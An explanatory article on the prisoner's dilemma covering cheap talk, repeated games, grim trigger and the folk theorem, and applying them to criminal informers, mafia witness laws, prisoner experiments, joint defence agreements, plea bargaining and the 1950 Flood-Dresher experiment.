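# How Repetition, Reputation, Retaliation and Communication Change the Prisoner's Dilemma

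## The prisoner's dilemma and ways to change it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Social scientists use the game to model arms races, price wars between two firms, and any exchange in which one side could take the goods without paying.

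Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for research on military strategy, and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain their work to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

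### The two suspects

Police have arrested two accomplices, A and B, and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same deal, which Hofstadter (1983) describes for general readers in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. If both stay silent, each will still serve two years on circumstantial evidence. If one informs and the other stays silent, the informer goes free and the other serves five years. If both inform, each serves four years.

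Each payoff in the table is five minus the number of years the player spends in prison. Starting from five avoids negative numbers and doesn't affect the differences between payoffs. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B stays silent (cooperates) | B informs (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A informs (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone (5 here). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (1), and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Hofstadter also requires R to exceed the average of T and S (here, 3 is greater than 2.5). This condition matters only when the players meet repeatedly, because without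 it they could do better by taking turns defecting than by cooperating every time.

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by staying silent and 5 by informing. If B informs, A gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by informing. A should therefore inform whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both inform and get 1 each, when each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed silent.

In game theory terms, defecting dominates cooperating, so the game has only one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. If both suspects are silent, either one gains by informing. If one defects and the other cooperates, the cooperator gains by defecting as well. If both defect, neither gains by switching, so mutual defection is the equilibrium. To see that defecting is better, A needs to know only A's own payoffs, not B's intelligence, character or motives.

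The argument for informing assumes that the numbers include everything the players care about. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that the usual story obscures this. Most people who imagine themselves in the cell feel something for the accomplice, and someone who would hate to walk free at a friend's expense does not rank that outcome above two years each. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that teachers of game theory mostly get the point right and that their students mishear it. Both agree that the entries in the table should sum up all of a player's concerns, including any concern for the other player. A suspect whose loyalty outweighs the lighter sentence therefore has different payoffs, and the argument for informing does not apply to that suspect.

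### Why talk alone changes nothing in a single game

Suppose the prosecutor lets the two suspects talk for ten minutes before they decide. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and not binding. If the suspects can exchange only cheap talk and care only about their payoffs, talking doesn't help them, because it leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. A still gets 5 instead of 3 by confessing if B keeps a promise to stay silent, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it.

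*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether a listener should believe a speaker's stated plan. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Someone who tells a friend which restaurant they are going to passes both tests, because they want company and would gain nothing by sending the friend to the wrong place.

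The message "I will stay silent" fails both tests. A wants B to believe it whatever A plans to do, because B's silence gives A three extra points if A stays silent and four if A informs. Once B believes it, A does best by informing. Even if B believes A, B has no reason to stay silent in return, because informing on a silent partner scores 5 points.

Farrell and Rabin then ask why textbooks put the prisoners in separate cells if talking would make no difference. Part of their answer is that real prisoners might use the conversation to change the game. If a suspect threatens to kill an informer and the accomplice believes the threat, the accomplice's payoff from informing changes. The threat is as easy to make as a promise, but it refers to a consequence that the original payoff table does not include.

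### When the players meet again

The game described so far is one-shot, meaning the players play it once and have no later dealings. In a repeated game, they may play many rounds. After each round, they play another with probability δ (delta), called the continuation probability, and nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. δ can also represent patience, because a player who values a point next month at nine tenths of a point today makes the same calculation as one who thinks there is a nine in ten chance of playing again next month.

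When the game is repeated, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. The simplest strategy based on such a threat is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, described this strategy in the early 1950s in comments on a draft of Flood's report.

Suppose B follows grim trigger and A is deciding what to do. If A cooperates throughout, A earns R in every round that takes place. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so A can expect

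R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

If A defects now, A gets T once. B then defects for ever, and the best A can do in reply is defect as well and earn P in each later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

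The top of the fraction is what a defector gains today, and the bottom is the difference between the temptation payoff and the payoff in the rounds that follow. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 points. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3, so the threat does not deter A. A does no better by defecting later, because the players face the same future from every round they reach. B would also want to carry out the threat, because once A is going to defect for ever, B only loses by cooperating.

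*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same threshold in a different notation. The threshold does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating alone, because the calculation assumes that B follows grim trigger. Real players rarely know this. Game theorists use the term strategic uncertainty for situations where a player knows the rules and the payoffs but not which strategy the other will follow. Such a player has good reason to worry about S, and the laboratory evidence supports this.

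### The folk theorem and its cost

Grim trigger is one of many ways to sustain cooperation. The general result is the folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If players are patient enough and have no known last round, any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than they could secure on their own can be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P (1 point) by defecting, so any pattern that averages more than 1 point for each player qualifies.

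That covers full cooperation, at 3 points each, but also some unattractive arrangements. Suppose A and B cooperate for three rounds, and in every fourth round A defects while B cooperates. A averages 3.5 points a round and B 2.25. If defecting in protest would set off permanent defection, with each player getting 1 point a round, a patient B does best to accept this arrangement.

Permanent defection is an equilibrium too, however patient the players are. If B will defect in every round no matter what A does, A loses a point each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. So repetition makes cooperation possible, but the theory doesn't predict that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that for any fraction between zero and one, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds.

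Economists have found this multiplicity of equilibria awkward. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole, who called it "an embarrassment of riches", and they criticise the common practice of assuming that players who could cooperate in equilibrium will do so. The theory is consistent with lasting trust, lasting hostility and most things in between, so it cannot predict which of them two particular people will arrive at. There is also no single best strategy. Defecting from the start is the best reply to a player who always defects, but against grim trigger, with δ above 0.5, it forfeits a long run of 3s.

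### Armstrong's formulation

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a single description for two seemingly very different remedies, repetition and death threats. In his account, the dilemma is resolved only when the players know that the one-sided outcomes are impossible. Without those two outcomes, the choice is between 3 points each and 1 point each, so there is no dilemma.

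Armstrong gives several examples of how one-sided outcomes, in which only one player defects, can be prevented or discouraged. Someone who plays against an identical copy of themselves will make the same choice as the copy, so a one-sided outcome is impossible. Against tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, nobody can achieve one consistently. If the other prisoner is a Mafia don, the payoff table should include a large negative number for the informer, who can expect a horrible death. Contracts also often exist to make a one-sided outcome impossible or expensive. Armstrong concluded that people should think more about blocking outcomes and less about reaching agreement.

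Tit-for-tat shows both why the idea is appealing and why the word "impossible" is imprecise. A player can reach a one-sided outcome against tit-for-tat at any time by defecting, but staying there is difficult. Someone who defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Defecting once is better only if 5 is more than 3 + 3δ, which means δ is below two thirds. This threshold is higher than grim trigger's 0.5 because the punishment is milder. Above two thirds, a player can still reach the one-sided outcome but does worse overall than by cooperating.

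In a related correction, a commenter on the post wrote that the one-sided outcomes need only be unlikely enough, not impossible. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that a player who weighs payoffs by their probabilities cannot treat a chance of almost zero very differently from a chance of exactly zero. Armstrong accepted the correction. Another commenter calculated how likely the players must be to make the same move. If p is the probability that the other player makes the same move as you, whichever move you make, then cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

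The Mafia don example is weaker than it looks because fear of the don gives the other prisoner a reason to stay silent, but nothing stops the don from informing. Threats protect both prisoners only if each has something to fear from the other or from the other's friends. The calculation of how large this outside penalty must be is simple and belongs with the case of the arrested accomplices.

When there are penalties and later rounds, it would be more exact to say that neither player expects to gain by trying for a one-sided outcome. This wording is less striking than Armstrong's, but readers can check it against the payoffs.

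### Solving the game or changing it

The strongest objection in the comments, from a commenter called ThisSpaceAvailable, was that Armstrong had not resolved anything. ThisSpaceAvailable wrote that if the one-sided outcomes are impossible, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and is "just Cake or Death", a joke name for an easy choice. The one-shot dilemma excludes retaliation by definition, and players who can sue each other for breaking an agreement are in effect playing a repeated game. Another commenter, Vaniver, accepted these points but replied that the whole aim was to replace the dilemma with Cake or Death.

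The philosophers of science Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) make the same point about definitions in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*. They write that changing the incentives or the information turns the situation into something other than a prisoner's dilemma, with a different expected result. The objectors are right about this, but Vaniver is also right, because "resolving the dilemma" can mean two things.

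Solving the game would mean showing that a player with exactly these payoffs, in a single encounter, ought to cooperate. People who attempt this usually ask some form of the question "what if everybody behaved like that?", which Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, attributes to Spinoza, Kant and his own mother. He replies that his choice does not determine what others do, so what would happen if everybody followed him is irrelevant. Binmore regards the standard analysis as trivial and the attempts to refute it as fallacies. Of Armstrong's examples, only the identical copy belongs to this dispute. The 71 per cent calculation also belongs to it, since both treat a player's own choice as evidence about what the other will choose. Opponents of that reasoning reply that a player has no control over the other's move.

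The other, practical meaning is that two people in a real situation cooperated, or could come to cooperate, because they were playing a different game from the one in the table. The don, the contract and the prospect of another meeting all change the game in this way. Repetition is a slightly special case, because each round taken by itself still has T > R > P > S, so the temptation to defect remains. Repetition changes the set of strategies. A player now chooses a rule for what to do after every possible history, and no rule is best against all others in the way that defecting was when the game was played once.

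Anyone who explains cooperation by saying that the players' real payoffs were not those of a prisoner's dilemma is making a claim about facts. The claim needs evidence other than the cooperation itself, such as a record of reprisals or a fine set by statute. If cooperation alone were enough to show that the payoffs were different, no observation could count against the explanation. Northcott and Alexandrova raise a similar worry when they say that economists define utility so thinly that almost any behaviour could pass for maximising it. Farrell and Rabin come close to the problem in a footnote, where they say that people who play the dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other did. That may well be true, but it also needs evidence beyond the fact that they cooperate.

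### What messages can do

Talk alone does not change the payoffs of a one-shot game, yet people who can communicate often cooperate. In Hofstadter's favourite version of the dilemma, a buyer and a dealer who never meet leave bags for each other in a forest once a month, and either can leave an empty bag. An empty bag sends a message of sorts, but it is also a move, and it deprives the other party of a month's supply. Out-of-band communication means messages sent outside the moves of the game, before or during play, such as a note in the bag or a word from another of the dealer's customers. Such messages can serve three purposes, each of which depends on different conditions.

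Communication can help players agree on a plan. This is useful only when a game has more than one equilibrium, so it doesn't apply to the one-shot dilemma, but it is important in the repeated game, which the folk theorem shows can have many. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm telling its competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both firms understand this as a proposal to follow trigger strategies, and both are patient enough, the message is self-committing, since each firm does best to keep to the plan as long as it expects the other to. The message is not self-signaling, because a firm that meant to cheat would also want its rival to cut output. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued, about a different game with the same feature, that a listener should therefore ignore such a message. Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal in practice, and they noted that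 antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices.

A promise is a statement about the speaker's own next move. It can work even in a single encounter if breaking it would leave the speaker worse off, for example through a lawsuit or a bad conscience. Such a promise is not cheap talk, because making it changes the speaker's payoffs. A television game show has supplied some evidence on whether ordinary people feel bound in this way when large sums are at stake and no court will enforce their promises.

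Messages can also carry information about past conduct. A player's reputation is what others believe the player will do, based on that record. Without reputations, a player who never meets the same partner twice is playing a series of one-shot games and can cheat without consequences. If the next partner has heard about the cheating, the cheat may lose future business, as would happen between two people who keep meeting. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that compared this kind of information with talk about intentions. People played three simple games under three conditions: knowing nothing about their opponents, after exchanging cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents had done in the previous round. Both talk and observation produced more cooperation than no information, and which worked better depended on the game.

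Those players saw the record itself, but a merchant who asks about a stranger usually gets only someone's word, which is again cheap talk. The informant may be a competitor with a reason to slander the stranger, or a friend with a reason to hide the stranger's bad debt.

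## Arrested accomplices: retaliation and lawyers who talk to each other

Real suspects have more to consider than the sentences on offer. They may have to live among the people they inform on, or in a prison where other inmates attack informers, and many have lawyers who know one another. The effects are easier to work out with simpler prison terms than those in the opening example, such as the ones *Conspirators' Privilege and Innocents' Refuge* (Lerner, 2002) takes from the writer William Poundstone. If both suspects stay silent, each serves one year on a lesser charge. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the partner serves three years. If both inform, each serves two.

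Informing always saves A one year in this version: the sentence falls from one year to nothing if B is silent, and from three years to two if B informs. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces Albert Tucker's original handout of May 1950, which used fines and rewards but gave confessing the same one-unit advantage. A lone confessor gains one unit and the partner loses two, both lose one if both confess, and neither gains nor loses if both stay silent. Subtracting one from each of Tucker's figures gives Poundstone's prison terms as negative numbers.

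### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the suspects belong to a gang that punishes informers. Let c be the loss a suspect expects from informing, measured in years of prison. If an informer has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, and would serve thirty years to avoid an attack, c is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 years. The table shows A's total loss in years, so lower numbers are better.

| | A stays silent | A informs, no retaliation | A informs, gang punishes every informer | A informs, gang punishes only those who betray a silent partner |
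|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B stays silent** | 1 | 0 | c | c |
| **B informs** | 3 | 2 | 2 + c | 2 |

If the gang punishes every informer, informing still saves a year of prison but also brings a punishment as bad as c more years in prison. If c is greater than 1, silence is the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. Each suspect then serves one year, even if they don't trust each other and can't speak.

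A gang might punish an informer only if the partner stayed silent. If that punishment is as bad as c years in prison, silence is still the best reply to silence when c is greater than 1. But if B informs, A serves three years by staying silent and two by informing, with no punishment from the gang. Mutual informing therefore remains an equilibrium alongside mutual silence, and A's choice depends on what A expects B to do. If p is the probability that B stays silent, A's average penalty is p + 3(1 − p) years for silence and cp + 2(1 − p) years for informing. Silence is better for A when p is greater than 1/c. A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will stay silent if c is 1.25, but only more than 25 per cent sure if c is 4.

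Talking before questioning could help here, although it could not in the basic one-shot game. "I will stay silent" is now self-committing by Farrell and Rabin's tests, because if the partner believes it and stays silent, the suspect does best by staying silent too. If c is above 2, the message is also self-signaling, because a suspect who planned to inform would want the partner to inform too. Two years in prison would be better than the penalty for betraying a silent partner.

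A penalty that is too small can do harm. In the opening example, informing saves a suspect two years if the partner stays silent, but only one if the partner also informs. If every informer expects a penalty of 1.5 years, each suspect wants to do the opposite of the other. Unless a suspect chooses at random, the only equilibria are the outcomes in which one informs and the other stays silent. The threat must also cover both suspects, as the example of the Mafia don showed.

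Prosecutors can also change the payoffs. Lerner points out that American prosecutors have almost unreviewable discretion over charges, immunity and requests for shorter sentences. Suppose a prosecutor can raise the threatened sentence for staying silent while the partner informs from three years to six. Informing then saves a suspect four years if the partner informs, so a gang that punishes every informer needs an expected penalty above four years to make silence dominant. With a penalty between one and four years, there are again two equilibria, and each suspect has to guess what the other will do.

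### Harm to informers in the United States

The size of c is difficult to estimate for actual suspects. In 2015 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges, prosecutors' offices, public defenders, representatives of court-appointed lawyers and chief probation officers about harm to people who had helped the government. American lawyers call such people "cooperators", though in game theory they would be defectors. *Survey of Harm to Cooperators* (Williams, Stienstra and Astrada, 2016) reports at least 571 instances of harm to defendants and witnesses over three years. The total includes threats, and respondents most often described threats of physical harm to informers or their friends and families. Defendants were most at risk in custody.

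Respondents often said that others had identified an informer through court documents or proceedings. According to *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent?* (Hornby, 2019), the Federal Bureau of Prisons said as early as 2001 that inmates were pressing one another for copies of the reports that judges use in sentencing. Inmates call these documents "paperwork" and use them to check a newcomer's reputation. Someone who arrives from another city can say "I never informed on anyone", but that is cheap talk. A court document is harder to fake, and an inmate who refuses to produce one invites suspicion.

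The 571 instances come to about 190 a year. Prosecutors asked for shorter sentences for 7,128 informers in fiscal year 2017, so a crude comparison gives fewer than three instances of harm for every hundred new informers. At that rate, the risk of retaliation would outweigh a one-year cut in sentence only for a suspect who would serve more than about 37 years to avoid being harmed. The true risk could be lower, because a judge, a prosecutor and a defender may all have reported the same attack. It could also be higher, because some victims tell nobody and an informer with a long sentence remains at risk for years. The judges, prosecutors and defenders were also relying on memory.

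A more basic problem with the comparison is that the recorded rate of harm may understate the danger of informing. Suspects who expected the worst retaliation probably stayed silent, which gave nobody a reason to attack them. Respondents said fear had made both defendants and witnesses less willing to help prosecutors, but the survey could not measure how many more people would have informed if nobody had threatened them.

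Hornby describes more vivid testimony from a 2015 Texas case. Prosecutors who wanted documents in the case to stay sealed called two prison officials and a fellow prosecutor, who described threats, assaults and killings that followed the exposure of informers. In some cases an inmate had only passed information to prison staff. This testimony is harder to generalise from, because the prosecutors had an incentive to choose the worst examples.

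### Sentence reductions and sealed records

The state can make informing more rewarding or retaliation less likely. In the US federal courts, the main reward is a shorter sentence. Where a statute sets a minimum term, a judge can usually go below it only if the prosecutor files a motion saying that the defendant gave "substantial assistance" in investigating or prosecuting someone else. Competition authorities offer a comparable deal to firms that confess to a cartel. Hornby, a federal judge, reports that prosecutors sought substantial-assistance reductions for 7,128 defendants in 2017, or 10.8 per cent of everyone sentenced that year. The share was 34.8 per cent in the district that includes Philadelphia and 2.6 per cent in western Washington state. The gap is so wide that it probably reflects differences in prosecutors' habits as well as in suspects' fears.

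Secrecy reduces c, because a gang can't punish an informer it can't identify. In 2002 the Bureau of Prisons barred inmates from keeping presentence reports in their cells. But the courts soon put criminal files online, and by 2006 the website whosarat.com was using them to expose informers and undercover agents.

If courts sealed only informers' files, a sealed file would itself identify an informer. After the 2016 survey, a committee of judges therefore recommended adding a sealed supplement to every file, whether or not the defendant had informed. Some judges apply the same idea in court by holding a private conference with the lawyers at every sentencing. A task force later proposed that courts send certain documents only to the prison warden, for inmates to read in a secure room. No inmate could then keep the documents, so failing to show them would not suggest that someone had informed.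 The task force also proposed that prisons discipline anyone who forces another inmate to produce them.

Hornby objects to hiding the reason for a sentence because victims and the public are entitled to know it, and because defence lawyers need to know what earlier informers received so that they can argue for their own clients. Hornby also doubts that secrecy would work. Repeated delays in sentencing, a reduced charge in a conspiracy case, or testimony at a trial can all reveal an informer. This matters to the dilemma because sealed records do little to reduce the retaliation a suspect expects for informing if former associates can identify informers without them.

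### Italy's law for mafia informers

Italy offered mafia informers rewards and protection. The mafia's code of silence, *omertà*, had helped defeat earlier prosecutions. In a trial that began in 1969, all sixty-four defendants from the Sicilian town of Corleone went free after witness intimidation and evidence tampering. The first important informer, Tommaso Buscetta, came forward in the 1980s. He and a second informer supplied most of the crucial evidence at the Palermo "Maxi Trial", which ended in 1987 with 360 of the 474 defendants convicted. Buscetta received a new identity in the United States.

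Few mafiosi followed Buscetta's example until 1991, when Italy began offering a full or partial amnesty to members whose information led to further prosecutions, and protection to those whom informing had put in danger. The amnesty gave members more to gain by informing, and protection reduced the expected harm from retaliation. More than a thousand mafiosi had informed by the time *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the policy.

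Acconcia and colleagues conclude that the programme appears to have deterred crime and helped prosecutors. They compared prosecution rates by province and found that, after 1991, the trend for mafia groups differed from that for other criminal organisations. The programme also seemed to work better where the courts were more efficient. But the figures from before 1991 exist only as broad totals, so the researchers could not reliably compare prosecution rates before and after that year. They also found that more convictions of bosses went with more informers, but a vigorous investigation could have produced both, since accomplices rarely informed until they were under investigation.

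The policy could also make it easier for the mafia to recruit. If recruits know they can escape punishment later by informing, joining is less risky, and a boss can hire them for less. In the researchers' model, the best amnesty balances this cheaper recruitment against the additional convictions.

Several leading bosses, including Totò Riina, refused to help prosecutors even when they faced multiple life sentences. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 former accomplices in the protection programme came from the 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, which recruits largely among blood relatives. A member who informs there may be sending a brother or cousin to prison, and a new identity does not change that.

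### The dilemma with real prisoners

People might also stay silent out of loyalty, without any threat. Khadjavi and Lange (2013) came closer to testing this than earlier studies had. In *Prisoners and their dilemma*, they asked inmates of a German women's prison and female students to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned seven points each, and two defectors earned three each. If only one player defected, the defector earned nine and the other earned one.

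When both players moved at the same time, 37 per cent of the students cooperated. The figure for inmates was 56 per cent according to Reason's *Study* and 55 per cent according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners*. In a second version, one player moved first and the other saw that move before responding. Cooperation rose to 63 per cent among students who moved first, but hardly changed among inmates. The two groups behaved alike when they moved second. Many cooperated after the other player had cooperated, though defecting would have earned them two more points. Only one of 29 inmates cooperated after seeing the other player defect.

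Many of the students seem to have been willing to cooperate but doubted that the other player would. Moving first gave them a chance to influence that player's choice. Lange told the Los Angeles Times that inmates may have found it harder to guess how other inmates think, and so had more reason to fear exploitation. That could explain why moving first made no difference to them, but it makes their high rate of cooperation in the simultaneous game more puzzling. Lange guessed that people survive better in prison if they cooperate.

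The inmates played for coffee and cigarettes, and the students for the equivalent in cash. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happens When You Test the Prisoner's Dilemma on Prisoners* notes that nobody was playing for years off a sentence. Coffee and cigarettes are worth having in prison, so the choices still had stakes. The experiment shows that many inmates would give up a small gain to cooperate with an anonymous partner, but not that they would give up years of freedom for an accomplice. Choosing a letter is also very different from testifying against a friend. The experiment didn't entirely remove the possibility of retaliation either, because, as Khadjavi and Lange warned, inmates were more likely than students to meet other participants afterwards.

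A later experiment makes prison life a less convincing explanation. Nese, O'Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation, Punishment and Organized Crime*, compared members of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples, with ordinary inmates and university students. Camorra inmates cooperated at a high rate, while ordinary inmates were more opportunistic. If prison taught people to cooperate, it should have had a similar effect on both groups of inmates. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were in different prisons and the Camorra inmates lived in separate high-security units.

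Nese and colleagues also ran a version in which a third person could punish the players. Camorra inmates punished heavily, whereas ordinary inmates punished less and were almost as likely to punish cooperation as defection. The arithmetic of retaliation assumes that someone will carry out the threat, even though doing so can be dangerous and may not benefit the punisher. The experiment offers some evidence that members of a criminal organisation are willing to carry out such threats. Among ordinary criminals, a threat to punish every informer and nobody else looks much less believable.

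### Lawyers who expect to meet again

Most suspects in business crimes have no gang to enforce silence. Lerner imagines two chief executives under investigation for fixing prices. They take the same train home and belong to the same golf club, but being able to talk doesn't solve their problem. One executive may already be helping the prosecutor, and if the other proposes a common story, that could lead to a charge of obstructing justice. Lerner concludes that the suspects in the original story lack trust in each other, and that putting them in the same room would not make their dilemma any less acute.

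Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García apply the Coase theorem to the same problem. The theorem holds that people who can bargain freely over clearly defined rights will reach the arrangement that is best for them jointly. For Poundstone's suspects, that arrangement is silence, because they then serve two years in total, against three if one informs and four if both do. They could agree that anyone who informs on a silent partner must pay that partner compensation worth k years. If k is above 1, the compensation outweighs the year saved by informing on a silent partner, and a suspect whose partner informs also does better by staying silent, because three years less the compensation is better than two years without it. Silence is then the dominant strategy. The selective gang threat leaves mutual informing as an equilibrium because it punishes the betrayer without compensating the victim.

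An agreement to stay silent is hard to enforce because no court will award damages to a suspect whose accomplice told the police the truth. Social disapproval is a weak substitute in Lerner's example, since a conviction hurts an executive's standing more than a reputation for betraying a friend does.

Defence lawyers can make more reliable promises because they meet again in other cases. A law firm that represents a company often can't represent all its employees, because their interests may conflict, so it refers employees to other lawyers, usually ones it knows and expects to work with again. Defence lawyers in business crime have few repeat clients, so they depend on these referrals. One told an interviewer that he had sent a potentially damaging witness to another lawyer because he wanted a friend in the case. A former prosecutor said that lawyers who relied on Edward Bennett Williams,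 a famous Washington defence lawyer, would be "off the list" if they abandoned him.

The legal scholar Pamela Karlan had suggested that the dilemma would reappear between the lawyers, each of whom would fear that the others were secretly making deals. Lerner replies that repetition makes it a different game because, as in the grim-trigger condition, the future business a lawyer would lose can outweigh the gain from making a deal now. The lawyer may gain little from a deal, since it is the client who gets the shorter sentence. This makes the lawyers' agreement more stable, but a lawyer who values future referrals may advise silence when the client would do better to inform.

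Lerner's account of the incentives is persuasive, but the evidence comes mainly from interviews, biographies and well-known cases. It shows that lawyers do business this way, but not how many suspects stayed silent as a result.

### Joint defence agreements

Lawyers who want to coordinate also need to share information safely. Under attorney-client privilege, a prosecutor normally can't force lawyers or clients to reveal what they said to each other in confidence. A client who tells an outsider what was said usually loses that protection. So if one executive speaks to the other's lawyer, a prosecutor could demand to know what they said, whatever the two had promised each other.

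The joint defence privilege removes this risk for people with a common legal interest. A federal court first recognised it in 1964. Lawyers often set out the terms in a written joint defence agreement, and one former prosecutor told Congress that these agreements could be two or three inches thick in Washington. Under such an agreement, suspects can share confidences through their lawyers or meet in person with a lawyer present. If one of them later informs, neither the informer nor the informer's lawyer may reveal what they learned from the others.

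Unlike in the original game, suspects whose lawyers talk to each other can follow what each of them is telling the prosecutor, so they have less reason to fear a secret betrayal. They can also test the prosecutor's claims. A prosecutor who says "your partner is about to talk" puts pressure on a suspect who can't check, but the partner's lawyer may be able to report that it isn't true.

This can also help innocent people. A prosecutor who wrongly suspects someone can use the same rewards and threats, and the suspect may give false evidence to escape a long sentence. Lerner considers protecting such people the best argument for the privilege. Supporters also say it lets lawyers divide the work and gives the defence a fairer chance against the prosecution.

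Critics fear that guilty suspects will use shared information to coordinate false stories. During the investigation of President Bill Clinton in the 1990s, his lawyers had agreements with lawyers for other witnesses, and a former prosecutor called such an arrangement a "perjury map". Lerner, who worked for the independent counsel's office from 1996 to 1998, shares much of this concern. He would restrict the privilege in criminal cases to people who have been charged or have good reason to expect charges. A minor witness with little to fear gains less from a pact with the main suspects and may do better staying away from them.

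### One prosecutor and many defendants

Coordination is much harder for defendants who have never met. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, ask why so many people plead guilty when prosecutors have the resources to try only a few. Pleading guilty differs from informing because a defendant can admit a crime without accusing anyone else, but it poses a similar problem. If all the defendants refused to plead guilty, prosecutors would have to drop most cases or offer much lighter sentences.

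Suppose a prosecutor has a hundred defendants, each of whom would certainly get ten years at trial, but can hold only five trials. If everyone refuses to plead guilty and the prosecutor picks five at random, each defendant faces a 5 per cent chance of ten years, or an average of six months. If the prosecutor instead publishes an order of priority, the first five know they will go to trial unless they plead guilty, so they accept an offer of nine years. The prosecutor still has all five trials available and can threaten the next five, who accept for the same reason. Eventually all hundred plead guilty and receive 900 years between them, compared with fifty if they had all held out.

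Pleading guilty is not a dominant choice here, because someone near the bottom of the list would do better to refuse if everyone above also refused. Resistance breaks down from the top of the list, because refusing together would hurt only the first defendants and mostly benefit the others. The prosecutor doesn't need a formal list if defendants already know that murder cases take priority over thefts.

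Retaliation does little to help these defendants. Even within small gangs, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar write, a defendant may be able to hide a guilty plea, but not testimony for the state. A large group of strangers also can't sign an enforceable contract to refuse all offers. If they signed non-binding pledges, those at the top of the list would withdraw first, which would give those below them reason to follow.

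Public defenders, the state-funded lawyers who represent many of these defendants, could in principle organise a strike, and some have tried. One New York defender said that prosecutors who had begun treating forgery more seriously than robbery backed down when forgery defendants refused to plead guilty to serious charges. A Manhattan prosecutor replied that a strike would soon end once a few defendants received long sentences at trial. Lawyers also have a duty to each client, so they must tell a client about a good offer even if accepting it hurts the other defendants.

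A successful strike might not last, because the state could replace public defenders with individual lawyers, who would find it harder to organise. The state could also increase prosecutors' budgets or make trials cheaper. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore do not claim that defendants as a group would be better off without plea bargaining.

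## Games with a known last round

In January 1950, two of Flood and Dresher's colleagues at RAND played in the first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game set to last exactly a hundred rounds. According to Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008), the players were Armen Alchian and John Williams. Alchian was an economist and Williams a mathematician. Defence lawyers who refer clients to one another, by contrast, have no fixed date on which their dealings will end.

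Flood and Dresher wanted to see whether people would learn to play the equilibrium. Roth (1993) explains in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they expected their game to be a hard test, because equilibrium play earned both players much less than cooperation would. Unlike players in some later experiments of fixed length, Alchian and Williams could not talk to each other. They learned only each other's moves. The payoffs were in pennies and favoured Williams. Alchian's payoff comes first in each cell.

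| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If both players had defected in all 100 rounds, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Only one breakdown of the rounds fits both these counts and the earnings: both cooperated in 60 rounds, both defected in 14, Alchian alone defected in 18, and Williams alone defected in 8.

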